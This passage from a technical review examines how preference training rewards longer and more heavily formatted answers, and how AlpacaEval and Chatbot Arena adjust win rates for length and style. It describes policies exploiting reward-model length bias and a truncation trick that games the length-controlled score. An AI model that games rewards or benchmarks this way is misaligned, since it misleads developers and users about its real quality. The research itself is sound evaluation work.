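To see why length is so hard to remove, Singhal and colleagues tracked individual pairs through several passes of reward-model training and recorded how far the model scored the labelled winner above the loser. For most pairs, this margin stayed near zero, meaning that the model never learned to tell the two answers apart. Where the margin became large in either direction, the model mostly favoured the longer answer, correctly when that answer was the labelled winner and wrongly when it was the loser. A small group of easy pairs in which the longer answer won seems to dominate what the model learns.

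Training only on low-confidence pairs did not solve the problem. On WebGPT, it lowered the correlation only from 0.72 to 0.67, and accuracy dropped on all three datasets. A 13-billion-parameter reward model raised accuracy only slightly, so the small size of the original models was probably not the main obstacle.

PPO doesn't necessarily lengthen answers. In a separate run, Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model on judgments of harmlessness, for which a short refusal often scores well. The model's scores had a correlation of about −0.3 with length, and training with PPO against that model did not lengthen answers. DPO lengthened answers on all three helpfulness datasets, from 100 to 164 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 248 on Stack and from 59 to 68 on RLCD. The preference data evidently matter more than the choice between PPO and DPO.

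### Planting a preference for bold text and lists

Zhang and colleagues added a bias to the training data instead of studying one already in the labels, as Singhal and colleagues did. This let them control the bias's size and trace its effect from the data to the final policy. They started with pairs from UltraFeedback, removed the samples that contained the formatting being tested, and trained a reward model on the rest. They then added a few pairs of answers with identical wording, where only the preferred answer had bold text or a list. The table shows how often the resulting reward models chose the formatted version in edited test pairs.

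| Planted pairs as a share of the data | Chose bold text | Chose lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51% |
| 0.14% | 61% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66% | 74% |
| 0.70% | 88% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | not reported | 79.5% |

The full set had 71,600 pairs before filtering, so 0.7% is at most about 500 pairs.

So few planted pairs can have this effect because the winner and loser in each differ in only one way. Ordinary pairs differ in many ways, which makes it harder for the reward model to learn which differences matter. Zhang and colleagues had also removed other formatted answers, so the remaining data contained few counterexamples. Real datasets contain formatted losers as well as formatted winners, so the 0.7% figure does not estimate how much natural bias it takes to distort a reward model.

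The bias carried over to the policies. With best-of-n sampling from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a reward model biased towards both features, the share of answers with bold text rose from 42.8% to 51.9% as the number of candidates increased, and the share with lists rose from 57.1% to 64.4%. Ordinary DPO also increased both shares. Both shares rose even with the reward model that had no planted pairs, so cleaning the data had not removed every preference for formatting.

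For their remaining runs, Zhang and colleagues used a Llama-3-8B model that had been through only supervised fine-tuning and hardly ever used bold text. They compared ordinary (offline) DPO with PPO and online DPO, two methods in which the policy keeps generating new answers for the reward model to score. Online DPO trains in several rounds, each using new pairs collected from the latest policy. All the DPO runs used the same number of reward-model scores. The win rate in the table is AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate. GSM8K and MATH contain mathematics problems, and HumanEval contains programming tasks.

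| | Answers with bold | Answers with lists | Win rate | GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.4% | 27.0% | 10.2% | 76.9 | 30.0 | 63.4 |
| Offline DPO | 4.2% | 44.8% | 21.4% | 79.4 | 31.4 | 63.4 |
| Online DPO | 26.9% | 55.6% | 33.1% | 80.5 | 30.7 | 62.8 |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 28.8% | 73.6 | 30.6 | 64.0 |

Both online methods amplified the bias more than offline DPO did. In offline DPO, the pairs came from the starting model, which rarely wrote in bold, so there were few bold answers to reward. In online training, each update makes formatted answers a little more common, so the reward model has more of them to score highly. One round of online DPO on 20,000 prompts produced about as much formatting as offline DPO on 60,000.

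The win rate more than tripled under online DPO, while the mathematics and programming scores changed by less than four points. Better presentation could explain this, but so could better answers to the everyday requests that make up most of AlpacaEval. Zhang and colleagues would have needed an otherwise identical online run with an unbiased reward model to measure the contribution of formatting, and the table doesn't include one.

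They list two public models that other developers trained from the same starting model without planted pairs. One used bold text in 41.5% of its answers and had a win rate of 31.3%. The other used bold text in only 7.9% but had a slightly higher win rate of 33.4%, though 57% of its answers contained lists. A high win rate therefore doesn't require much bold text. The planted bias was also not extreme by the standards of the time, since ordinary preference data led one of these models to use even more bold text than the planted pairs did. However, the developers used more preference data, so the comparison is loose.

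### Experiments with newer models

Both studies used 7- or 8-billion-parameter models that are now several generations old, and measured quality mainly with AI judges. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that answers still get longer during preference training, but that much less of the measured gain depends on the added length.

Preference data still favour longer answers. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, the preferred answer was at least 538 tokens longer than the rejected one in a fifth of the unfiltered pairs that a GPT model had judged. The figure was 564 tokens for pairs built by a rule instead of by judging each answer, so removing the AI judge does not remove the imbalance. The labels can still affect answer length. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), a model trained on GPT-4o's preferences wrote answers about 200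 characters longer than a model trained on pairs in which the answer from the larger of two models counted as the better one.

Scores from newer reward models correlate less strongly with length on some measures. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.53 between length and score for a standard reward model on RM-Bench, but that benchmark includes short and long versions of the same answer by design. The audit by Fein and colleagues compared many answers to the same prompt, which is closer to the method of Singhal and colleagues. It found an average within-prompt correlation of about 0.10, compared with 0.55 to 0.72 in the older study.

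Answers can grow even when the correlation is weak, because reinforcement learning applies the same small preference repeatedly. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* trained Qwen3-4B against a recent Skywork reward model using GRPO, a relative of PPO that compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same prompt. Average length on Arena-Hard-Auto rose from 1,139 to 2,374 tokens, and the larger Qwen3-8B showed a similar increase.

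In a second version, they multiplied each reward by a factor that shrinks as an answer gets longer relative to its group:

| | Arena-Hard-Auto score | Tokens | AlpacaEval score | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 66.6 | 1,139 | 40.1 | 737 |
| GRPO | 85.8 | 2,374 | 33.9 | 1,993 |
| GRPO with length rescaling | 85.9 | 1,377 | 44.1 | 859 |
| Qwen3-8B before training | 77.2 | 1,171 | 50.2 | 778 |
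| GRPO | 90.6 | 2,343 | 53.5 | 1,670 |
| GRPO with length rescaling | 92.8 | 1,178 | 55.8 | 765 |

On Arena-Hard-Auto, the restrained 4B model gained as much as the unrestrained one while adding only about a fifth as many tokens. On AlpacaEval, ordinary GRPO lowered the 4B model's score, while the restrained version raised it. These gains clearly did not come from the extra length. The result is very different from the 2% non-length share on WebGPT, but the two measure different things. Singhal and colleagues examined how an unrestrained policy had earned its reward, whereas the Qwen experiment tested whether a restrained policy could reach the same benchmark score.

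Another possible reason this succeeded where Singhal and colleagues' length penalty mostly failed is that it multiplies the reward by a length factor instead of subtracting a penalty. A policy can reduce a subtracted penalty by writing less, however bad the answer is, but a poor answer gains little from being short when the reward is multiplied. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) points out that when the answers in a group have nearly equal quality scores, the length factor can still decide which ones training encourages or discourages. *Nemotron 3 Nano* uses another group-based control and reports 30% less verbosity with no loss of accuracy. Neither result rules out the concern in *Reward Bias Substitution* that suppressing one bias shifts the pressure to another.

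The Qwen experiment controlled only length, so its gains could still come from formatting. *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on this. Each run trained Qwen3-4B-Base with PPO on 5,000 prompts, and the prompts and reward varied between runs. One run used chat prompts and a Skywork reward model. Another used mathematics problems and rewarded only correct final answers, so its reward included no preference for length or formatting.

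On Arena-Hard, the untrained model scored 26.5%, the mathematics run 64.2% and the chat run 79.4%. After an adjustment for length and Markdown, the mathematics run scored 62.8% and the chat run 77.0%. The chat run's lead shrank only from 15.2 to 14.2 points, even though its answers were longer. This suggests that length and visible formatting explain little of what the reward model added, although a statistical adjustment may not remove their effect completely.

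The mathematics run also achieved about seven tenths of the chat run's total improvement without any preference labels, so much of a headline gain can be unrelated to preference training. Qwen3-4B-Base had not been through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), so part of the improvement probably came from learning to answer questions properly. A finished SFT model has less to gain in this way, so formatting could make up a larger share of the improvement developers measure when they apply preference training to one.

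Yin and colleagues used no KL penalty in either run. When Singhal and colleagues removed the penalty from their length-only runs, the policy on RLCD lost nearly all of its advantage over the starting model, and the one on WebGPT lost half. The Skywork reward model produced large gains without the penalty, which suggests that it measures much more than length. A length-only run on Qwen would test this directly, but neither Yin and colleagues' study nor the length-rescaling study compared its reward model with one.

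The size of the remaining gain depends on the judge. Yin and colleagues used Qwen2-72B for their main results and repeated some comparisons with Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gemini also rated the chat run higher, but the chat run's lead over the mathematics run on Arena-Hard was 7.7 points, about half its lead with Qwen2-72B as the judge.

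## Win rates adjusted for length, and how much of the gain they leave

Most developers publish a model's win rate before and after preference training, often with the average length of its answers, but don't run controlled experiments on length. The individual verdicts behind those win rates can still be used to estimate how much length contributed, because they show how the judge's choices varied with the difference in length. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) proposed the best-known method in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*. Papers such as *SP^2DPO* (2026), which introduces a variant of DPO, still report the length-controlled win rate beside the raw one.

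### Calculating the length-controlled win rate

AlpacaEval has 805 prompts. The version that Dubois and colleagues adjusted uses GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from November 2023, as both the baseline and the judge. For each prompt, the judge gives a probability that the tested model's answer is better than the baseline's. The raw win rate is the average of these probabilities.

Dubois and colleagues fit a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

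$$q(y=1)=\sigma\left(\theta_m-\theta_b+\phi_{m,b}\tanh\left(\frac{\text{len}(z_m)-\text{len}(z_b)}{\text{std}(\text{len}(z_m)-\text{len}(z_b))}\right)+(\psi_m-\psi_b)\gamma_x\right)$$

Here z_m and z_b are the answers that the tested model m and the baseline b give to prompt x. The formula adds up three influences on the verdict:

- The model term, θ_m − θ_b, is the tested model's general advantage or disadvantage.
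- The length term depends on the difference in length, divided by its standard deviation. The tanh function keeps the result between −1 and 1, so extra length matters less and less as an answer grows. The coefficient φ measures how strongly the verdicts on this model vary with length.
- The instruction term allows for prompts that the baseline handles unusually well or badly. A baseline might be much better at programming than at other tasks, for example.

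To get the length-controlled win rate, they set the length difference to zero, which removes the length term, and average the remaining prediction over all prompts:

$$\text{winrate}^{\text{LC}}=100\cdot\mathbb{E}_x\left[\sigma\big(\theta_m-\theta_b+(\psi_m-\psi_b)\gamma_x\big)\right]$$

Suppose a model has a model term of −0.4 and the instruction term is zero. If its answer to a typical prompt is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's and φ is 0.9, the length term is 0.9 × tanh(1) = 0.685. The predicted raw win rate is then σ(−0.4 + 0.685) = 57%, but without the length term it is σ(−0.4) = 40%. The model seems to beat the baseline but would lose to it at equal length. If its answers were two standard deviations longer than the baseline's, the raw win rate would rise only to 61%, and the adjusted win rate would stay at 40%.

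The adjusted figure still behaves like a win rate. A model scores 50% against itself, and if model A scores 40% against model B, B scores 60% against A. Dubois and colleagues estimate the difficulty of the prompts once, from all the models on the leaderboard, and fit the other coefficients separately for each model, so adding a new model doesn't change the scores of the old ones.

The adjustment lowers the score of a model with long answers only if the judge's verdicts on that model improved with length. If the judge liked its long and short answers equally well, φ would be zero and the adjustment would change nothing. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* attributes the low adjusted score of its model trained on GPT-4o's preferences to that model's longer answers, which it says the correction penalizes. That explanation holds only if the judge favored the model's longer answers over its shorter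 ones.

### Tests of the adjusted score

Dubois and colleagues tested whether developers could raise a model's score just by asking it to write more. They instructed several models to be as concise as possible while keeping all necessary information, or to answer in as much detail as possible. The table shows the win rates for three of the models.

| Model and type of win rate | Concise | Standard | Detailed |
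|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, raw | 22.9% | 50.0% | 64.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, adjusted | 41.9% | 50.0% | 51.6% |
| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, raw | 13.7% | 18.3% | 24.6% |
| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, adjusted | 23.0% | 23.7% | 23.2% |
| Claude 2.1, raw | 9.2% | 15.7% | 24.4% |
| Claude 2.1, adjusted | 18.2% | 25.3% | 30.3% |

GPT-4 Turbo's raw win rate varied by 41 points depending on the instruction, while its adjusted win rate varied by about 10. For Mixtral, the adjustment removed nearly all the variation, but Claude 2.1 could still gain five points by writing in more detail. Some of the remaining variation may reflect real differences in quality, since a model told to be concise can leave out something useful.

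The adjusted scores also agreed better with the votes on Chatbot Arena. Across 38 models, the rank correlation between the two leaderboards rose from 0.94 to 0.98. The p-value for this increase was 0.07, which is modest evidence that it wasn't chance. Agreement with Arena voters can't prove that the adjustment removes all the effect of length, because those voters also picked longer answers more often than not. If the increase is real, it suggests that GPT-4 Turbo overrated length more than the voters did.

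On the March 2024 leaderboard, proprietary models with short answers gained most from the adjustment. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 averaged 1,140 characters per answer, and its win rate rose from 15.8% to 30.2%, which moved it up 20 places. The largest losses were among open models trained with RLHF. A version of Mistral trained with DPO, which also used best-of-16 sampling, averaged 2,616 characters per answer. Its win rate fell from 34.9% to 30.0%, which moved it down eight places. Dubois and colleagues consider this pattern consistent with developers of open models having exploited the benchmark's length bias.

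Ranks exaggerate some of these changes. Guanaco-13B, an open model near the bottom of the table, dropped 12 places when its win rate fell by half a point. A drop in rank also doesn't show how much of a model's improvement came from length, since measuring that requires the raw and length-adjusted win rates of its starting model as well.

### Cutting answers short to exploit the adjustment

A developer could game the adjusted score by cutting nearly all of a model's answers to a few characters, leaving intact only those that are much better than the baseline's and about as long. The short answers then lose and the full-length ones win. A regression fitted to these verdicts attributes the losses to length and predicts that the model would do very well if all its answers were as long as the baseline's.

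When Dubois and colleagues tried this with answers from GPT-4, the adjustment raised the truncated answers' win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. As a safeguard, they added a small penalty for large values of φ to the regression, so that it attributes bad results to the model term where it can and to the length term only for what is left. This lowered the truncated answers' score to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw figure, and had almost no effect on ordinary models.

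They also tested two simpler corrections. One computes separate win rates for prompts where the model's answer is longer than the baseline's and prompts where it is shorter, then averages the two. The truncation attack gained 40.8 points under this method, because a few good answers made up one of the two groups. The other divides the win rate by a function of the average length difference. The attack gained only 3.6 points under this method, less than under the regression, but the result no longer behaves like a win rate and correlated slightly less well with Chatbot Arena.

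Even when no one is trying to game the result, a milder form of the same problem can occur if nearly all of a model's answers are longer than the baseline's. Few comparisons then show how the model does at equal length, so the regression has to extrapolate. Singhal and colleagues had similar trouble with their first WebGPT run.

### Comparing answers of similar length

The alternative to extrapolating is to compare answers that are already about equally long. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) built AdapAlpaca, a version of AlpacaEval that does this. They had GPT-4 Turbo write five reference answers to each prompt, one in each 200-word range from 0 to 1,000 words. AdapAlpaca counts the words in the tested model's answer and has the judge compare it with the reference from the same range.

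In a test of the method, GPT-4 Turbo answered the prompts under three instructions, which asked for concise answers, detailed answers, or answers that were detailed, relevant and logical. People judged these answers against both the original references and the length-matched ones.

| Instruction | Judge, raw | Judge, length-controlled | People, original references | Judge, matched | People, matched |
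|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 16.0% | 35.2% | 10.8% | 28.4% | 29.6% |
| Detailed | 65.8% | 54.1% | 61.6% | 55.4% | 56.0% |
| Detailed, relevant and logical | 70.2% | 49.4% | 66.7% | 57.8% | 58.9% |

Hu and colleagues conclude that correcting for length afterwards is unreliable, because the length-controlled win rate differed from the human verdicts on the original references by as much as 24 points. The comparison is unfair because the people were choosing between answers of unequal length, while the length-controlled win rate estimates the result for equal length. The human verdicts on matched answers are a better standard. The length-controlled win rates differ from these by 5.6, 1.9 and 9.5 points, while the judge's verdicts on the matched answers are within about one point of them.

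The two methods' results differ most for the instruction to be detailed, relevant and logical, which raised GPT-4 Turbo's raw win rate from 50% to 70%. According to the regression, all of that increase came from length. With matched references, however, the model still won 58% of comparisons, and people agreed. An adjusted win rate is therefore an estimate that can differ by eight points between two reasonable methods applied to the same answers.

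Even with matching, a 210-word answer can be compared with a 390-word reference because both fall in the same range. Hu and colleagues also acknowledge that forcing an answer to a set length can harm it. A question that needs two sentences has no good 900-word answer, so a model that rambles may be compared with a reference that rambles too.

Both methods can also remove credit for useful content. When Hu and colleagues pasted GPT-4 Turbo's answer three times in a row, its win rate fell below 50%, so the judge wasn't rewarding length alone. They argue that longer answers win mainly because they contain more information.

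### Human verdicts on summaries, adjusted for length

Four years earlier, Stiennon and colleagues had fitted a similar regression to human raters' choices in the OpenAI summarization study. Its inputs were the identity of the two models and the logarithm of the ratio between the summaries' lengths. Setting that logarithm to zero gives the predicted preference at equal length. Because the regression uses a ratio, going from 20 to 40 tokens counts as much as going from 200 to 400. It also has a single length coefficient for all models, which assumes that extra length helps every model equally.

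After this adjustment, about two thirds of the larger model's gain from human feedback remained, as rated by people rather than an AI judge. Stiennon and colleagues also grouped summaries by length, and the model trained on feedback was better than the supervised one at every length.

Their figures for news articles show how much such an estimate can depend on the length coefficient. Raters scored each summary from 1 to 7. The supervised model's summaries averaged 127 characters and scored 4.41, while those of the model trained on feedback averaged 175 characters and scored 5.25. An extra 100 characters went with a score 0.38 points higher among the supervised model's summaries and 0.87 points higher among those of the model trained on feedback. At the lower rate, the extra 48 characters account for 22% of the 0.84-point gain, and at the higher rate they account for 50%.

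The higher rate may reflect better use of the extra space, which would make it partly an effect of the training. AlpacaEval's regression also estimates the effect of length separately for each model, so it can count a model's skill at writing longer answers as length bias.

### How much of the gain from DPO remains

In *SimPO*, Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) compared many training methods on AlpacaEval and published raw win rates, length-controlled win rates and average answer lengths for models before and after ordinary DPO. They made two of the starting models themselves by supervised fine-tuning of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. The others are chat models that Mistral AI, Meta and Google had released. The Gemma row combines their scores for the model before DPO with a DPO result from *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026).

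| Starting model | Characters per answer | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Share of gain left, in points | Share left, in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B after SFT | 914 → 1,477 | 6.2% → 12.5% | 8.4% → 15.1% | 106% | 86% |
| Llama-3-8B after SFT | 1,082 → 1,585 | 4.6% → 15.5% | 6.2% → 18.2% | 110% | 91% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 1,676 → 1,808 | 14.7% → 24.9% | 17.1% → 26.8% | 95% | 88% |
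| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 1,920 → 1,883 | 25.3% → 37.9% | 26.0% → 40.3% | 113% | 111% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, better labels | 1,920 → 2,000 | 25.3% → 47.5% | 26.0% → 48.2% | 100% | 99% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 1,571 → 1,900 | 38.1% → 70.4% | 51.1% → 66.9% | 49% | 49% |

The shares are calculated from the published scores. The share in points is the increase in the adjusted win rate divided by the increase in the raw one. This gives odd results for weak models. DPO made the fine-tuned Mistral-7B's answers 62% longer, yet the adjusted gain is larger than the raw gain. All the models in the table wrote shorter answers on average than GPT-4 Turbo, which averaged 2,049 characters, and the adjustment raised the Mistral model's scores both before and after DPO. The same change in quality moves a win rate by fewer points when the rate is near zero, so the adjustment raised the score after DPO more than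 the lower score before it.

Log-odds avoid this distortion. The log-odds of a win rate p are log(p/(1 − p)), and on this scale an increase from 5% to 10% counts about as much as one from 33% to 50%. The regression also adds its terms in log-odds. Calculated this way, 86% to 91% of the gain remained for the two SFT models and Mistral-7B-Instruct, whose answers got longer, and virtually all of it remained for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, whose answers stayed about the same length.

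These win rates are against GPT-4 Turbo, not against each model's SFT version. If the Bradley–Terry formula holds, they imply that the preference-trained Llama-3-8B would beat its SFT version about 79% of the time before the length adjustment and 77% after it. For Gemma, the figures are 79% and 66%.

The Gemma result is less certain because it combines figures from two papers. There is some reason to trust it, since *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* used preference data that Meng and colleagues had released, and its length-controlled scores for DPO on Gemma and Llama-3-8B-Instruct were within two points of theirs. But other papers differ far more. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) reports a raw win rate of 24.6% for DPO on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, while *SimPO* reports 47.5% with labels from the same reward model. The 24.6% is even lower than the 25.3%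 Meng and colleagues measured before any training, so taking the "before" score from one paper and the "after" score from another could hide the whole gain.

Hu and colleagues used matched references to test Tülu 2, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, before and after DPO. Average answer length is given in words.

| Tülu 2 model | Words per answer | Raw win rate | Length-matched win rate | Share of gain left, in points | Share left, in log-odds |
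|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 204 → 283 | 3.6% → 8.3% | 5.8% → 9.0% | 68% | 53% |
| 13B | 193 → 277 | 4.4% → 10.8% | 8.1% → 13.2% | 79% | 56% |
| 70B | 184 → 267 | 7.3% → 15.7% | 10.9% → 17.9% | 84% | 67% |

After adjusting for length, DPO still produced a gain at every size, but a smaller share of it remained than in most of the *SimPO* runs. The choice of scale also matters more. Length explained about a third of the 7B model's gain when measured in percentage points, and nearly half when measured in log-odds.

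Larger models can also make large gains after adjustment. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024), a later paper from the same institute, reports that DPO raised the length-controlled win rate of a 405-billion-parameter model from 30.4% to 49.8%. A final stage of reinforcement learning, which rewarded only answers that a program could verify, added another 1.6 points. The paper's summary table doesn't give raw win rates, so readers can't use it to calculate what share of the raw gain remains after adjustment.

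These results suggest that length explains less than half of the gain from ordinary DPO in most setups and about half in a few. Singhal and colleagues attributed a much larger share, 98%, to length on WebGPT, but they measured the gain with a reward model's scores rather than a judge's verdicts.

### Why the share differs between setups

The training pairs explain part of the variation. Meng and colleagues trained the two SFT models on UltraFeedback, whose answers came from other models. They describe the data for the Mistral SFT model as strongly biased towards length, and DPO lengthened that model's answers by 62%. For the Instruct models, they sampled five answers to each prompt from the starting model and had a reward model pick the best and the worst. The best and worst answers for Mistral-7B-Instruct were about equally long, and that model's answers grew by only 8%.

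The starting model's answer length also matters. Gemma-2-9B-it wrote much shorter answers than GPT-4 Turbo, and adjusting for length raised its win rate by 13 points before any further training. Much of its raw gain from DPO therefore came from removing the disadvantage its short answers had with this judge. Llama-3-8B-Instruct had no such disadvantage because its answers were already nearly as long as GPT-4 Turbo's.

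Gemma's raw score after DPO was higher than its adjusted score, even though its answers were still shorter than the baseline's on average. This can happen because the regression uses the length difference on each prompt. A few very long baseline answers can raise the baseline's average even if the tested model writes more on most prompts.

The training objective can make a large difference even with the same data. Meng and colleagues also trained Mistral-7B-Instruct with contrastive preference optimization, a DPO variant that doesn't compare the policy with its starting model. Average answer length almost doubled, from 1,676 to 3,245 characters. The variant's raw win rate was higher than ordinary DPO's (28.8% against 24.9%), but its length-controlled win rate was lower (23.8% against 26.8%). The adjustment removed about half of the variant's gain, so it does detect when a method wins by writing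 much more.

Better labels increased the gain without making answers much longer. When Meng and colleagues replaced the reward model that chose the training pairs for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, DPO's length-controlled gain rose from 14.3 to 22.2 points, and average length rose by 117 characters. The new reward model, ArmoRM, almost always preferred bold text in tests by Zhang and colleagues, so some of the extra gain could come from formatting.

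It is harder to explain why Tülu 2 kept less of its gain. Its answers grew by 39% to 45%, and those of the Llama-3-8B SFT model grew by a similar 46%, yet the Llama model kept about 90% of its gain in log-odds. The difference could come from the models and their preference data or from the adjustment method. Neither Hu and colleagues nor Meng and colleagues applied both methods to the same DPO run.

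### What a length-controlled gain can still include

Formatting is the largest omission from these figures. The regression has no term for headings, lists or bold text, and matching word counts doesn't control for them either. GPT-4 Turbo, the judge on AlpacaEval, strongly favoured bold text in tests by Zhang and colleagues. In their online DPO run with a planted formatting bias, the length-controlled win rate more than tripled. Dubois and colleagues note that the regression could include other features in the same way as length. Style control takes this approach with human votes.

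The choice of judge also affects adjusted scores. Dubois and colleagues repeated part of their leaderboard with three judges. Mistral Large's length-controlled win rate was 32.7% with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, 28.2% with Claude 3 Opus and 45.5% with Mistral Large itself. All three judges ranked the five models compared in the same order, so a ranking may be more reliable than the size of any gain.

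Sampling error is a smaller problem. Meng and colleagues report standard deviations of about one point for each win rate. Much of this error cancels when one gain is divided by the other, because the raw and adjusted scores are computed from the same verdicts. Still, differences of a few percentage points between the shares in the table mean little.

Some of their choices may also have widened the gap between the trained and starting models. For the Llama-3-8B SFT model, they tuned the sampling temperature (which controls how random the answers are) using DPO, then used the same temperature for the starting model. They also reported each method's best result after tuning its settings.

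The Instruct models are also limited as evidence about preference training because Meng and colleagues couldn't tell whether the developers had already applied RLHF to them. If so, the gains in the table come from a second round of preference training, and an earlier round may already have made the answers longer. The two SFT models are a cleaner test, and both kept roughly nine tenths of their gain in log-odds after the length adjustment.

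*AdaDPO* (2026), which proposes another DPO variant, reports both raw and length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval but says that Arena-Hard provided no length-controlled metric. It therefore could not fully separate length from quality on Arena-Hard, although the two methods it compared produced answers of nearly equal length.

AlpacaEval compares models with an old baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, which limits what it can show about newer models. By 2024, Meng and colleagues had trained a 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma that beat GPT-4 Turbo in 72.4% of comparisons after the length adjustment. Scores that high leave little room to distinguish stronger models, and the March 2024 leaderboard can't show which of today's models is better. Its rankings still show how much the order of models from that period depended on answer length.

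## What votes on public chatbot arenas show once style is accounted for

AlpacaEval's length adjustment corrects for the preferences of a single AI judge, whereas public arenas collect votes from people. A visitor enters a prompt, gets answers from two anonymous models, and picks one. Several arenas now adjust their rankings for length and formatting with a regression much like AlpacaEval's, which shows how much a model's rank depends on its style. The adjusted rankings can't directly show how much preference training improved a model, because developers usually enter only the finished version.

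### How an arena turns votes into scores

Chatbot Arena (later LMArena, now Arena) ranks models with the same Bradley–Terry formula that developers use to train reward models, but it gives each model one score, β, for all its answers. The probability that model A beats model B is σ(β_A − β_B), and a logistic regression finds the scores that best fit all the votes. A model therefore scores higher for winning half its votes against strong opponents than for winning half against weak ones. On the usual published scale, a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, and a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time.

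In August 2024, the research group that then ran the site added style to this regression. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* calls the method style control. It measures four features of each answer: the number of tokens, headers, bold elements and lists. With f_k as the amount of feature k in an answer, the formula becomes

$$P(A\text{ beats }B)=\sigma\Big(\beta_A-\beta_B+\sum_k\gamma_k z_k\Big),\qquad z_k=\text{normalize}\left(\frac{f_{k,A}-f_{k,B}}{f_{k,A}+f_{k,B}}\right)$$

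Dividing by the sum makes the difference relative, so a gap of 20 tokens counts about 17 times as much between answers of 20 and 40 tokens as between answers of 500 and 520. Normalizing then puts all four features in units of one standard deviation. γ_k measures how strongly votes are associated with feature k, and β now estimates how a model would do against opponents whose answers had the same style.

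Suppose model A beats model B in 60% of votes, and A's answers are typically one standard deviation longer but formatted the same way. LMSYS estimated a length coefficient of 0.249. Subtracting that from the log-odds of a 60% win rate, 0.405, leaves 0.156, so A would win 54% of votes at equal length, and length would account for about three fifths of its lead.

Because every model has its own score, the regression estimates γ mainly from how results between the same two models vary from prompt to prompt, such as whether A does better against B when A's answer is unusually long, rather than from wordy models winning more often overall. It then applies that estimate to the usual difference in length between the two models. This assumes that extra length wins votes at the same rate whether a model usually writes long answers or only occasionally does. Unlike AlpacaEval's regression, it also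 assumes that this rate is the same for all models.

LMSYS published the coefficients for three versions of the regression.

| Features included | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and Markdown | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Markdown only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

When the analysis includes both length and formatting, an advantage of one standard deviation in length raises the odds of winning by 28%, and the same advantage in lists raises them by 3%. LMSYS concludes that length was the dominant style factor. Leaving length out more than triples the coefficient for lists, so analyzing formatting alone would have attributed to lists votes that were associated with longer answers.

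### The August 2024 rankings

Five models shared sixth place before style control and ranged from fourth to eighteenth after it. The table shows their overall ranks and those of Claude 3 Opus, an older Anthropic model.

| Model | No control | Length only | Markdown only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash (experimental) | 6 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
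| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, small, cheap models whose high ranks had puzzled users, fell below most of the leading models. Llama-3.1-405B kept the same overall rank, although LMSYS describes it as having risen substantially. The only change was that the three models that had shared sixth place dropped below it. On a subset of hard prompts, Llama rose from fourth to third and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from second to a tie for first. The top two models overall, from OpenAI and Google, kept their places in every version of the ranking.

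Claude 3 Opus gained far more from the Markdown adjustment than from the length adjustment, although length had the larger coefficient. How much a model moves depends on the style of its answers as well as on the coefficient, and Claude 3 Opus may have used much less formatting than the models it was compared with. The Markdown-only regression also overstates the effect of formatting because it omits length, which may be why the model fell back from eighth to tenth when length was added.

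### Style control today, and its extension to tone

Style control has since become part of Arena's standard method. Arena's *FAQ* gives it as a reason for using Bradley–Terry, since extra features are easy to add to the formula. According to an August 2025 entry in Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the Search leaderboard would default to the formula without style control, because style affected votes differently there than in ordinary chat. This exception implies that other leaderboards already used style control by default. It also means that Arena doesn't treat the style coefficients from chat as fixed measures of human taste.

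In May 2026, Arena used the same technique to account for two biases unrelated to style, adding a term to the regression for each. It had begun turning some ordinary chats into comparisons partway through, and found that voters in these chats favoured the answer on the left and also favoured models from the same company as the model they had been talking to.

Arena used to give models the same rank when the votes couldn't separate them, as with the five in sixth place. It now gives every model its own rank, along with the range of ranks its confidence interval allows. A model can therefore move a few places after an adjustment without any clear change in its standing.

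In 2025, Arena added emojis and tone to the regression. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash read each conversation and sorted the chatbot's tone into five categories from very negative to very positive. With these features included, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell, while Claude 3.7, which wrote more neutrally, rose. Positive tone was still associated with winning when Arena left formatting out of the regression.

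Very positive answers won 64% of comparisons with neutral ones and 78% with negative ones. Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, which Arena attributes to prompts such as "Roast me", where the user wants harshness. These win rates don't adjust for which models wrote the answers, so very positive answers may have beaten neutral ones partly because the stronger models wrote more cheerfully.

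### The Llama 4 Maverick case

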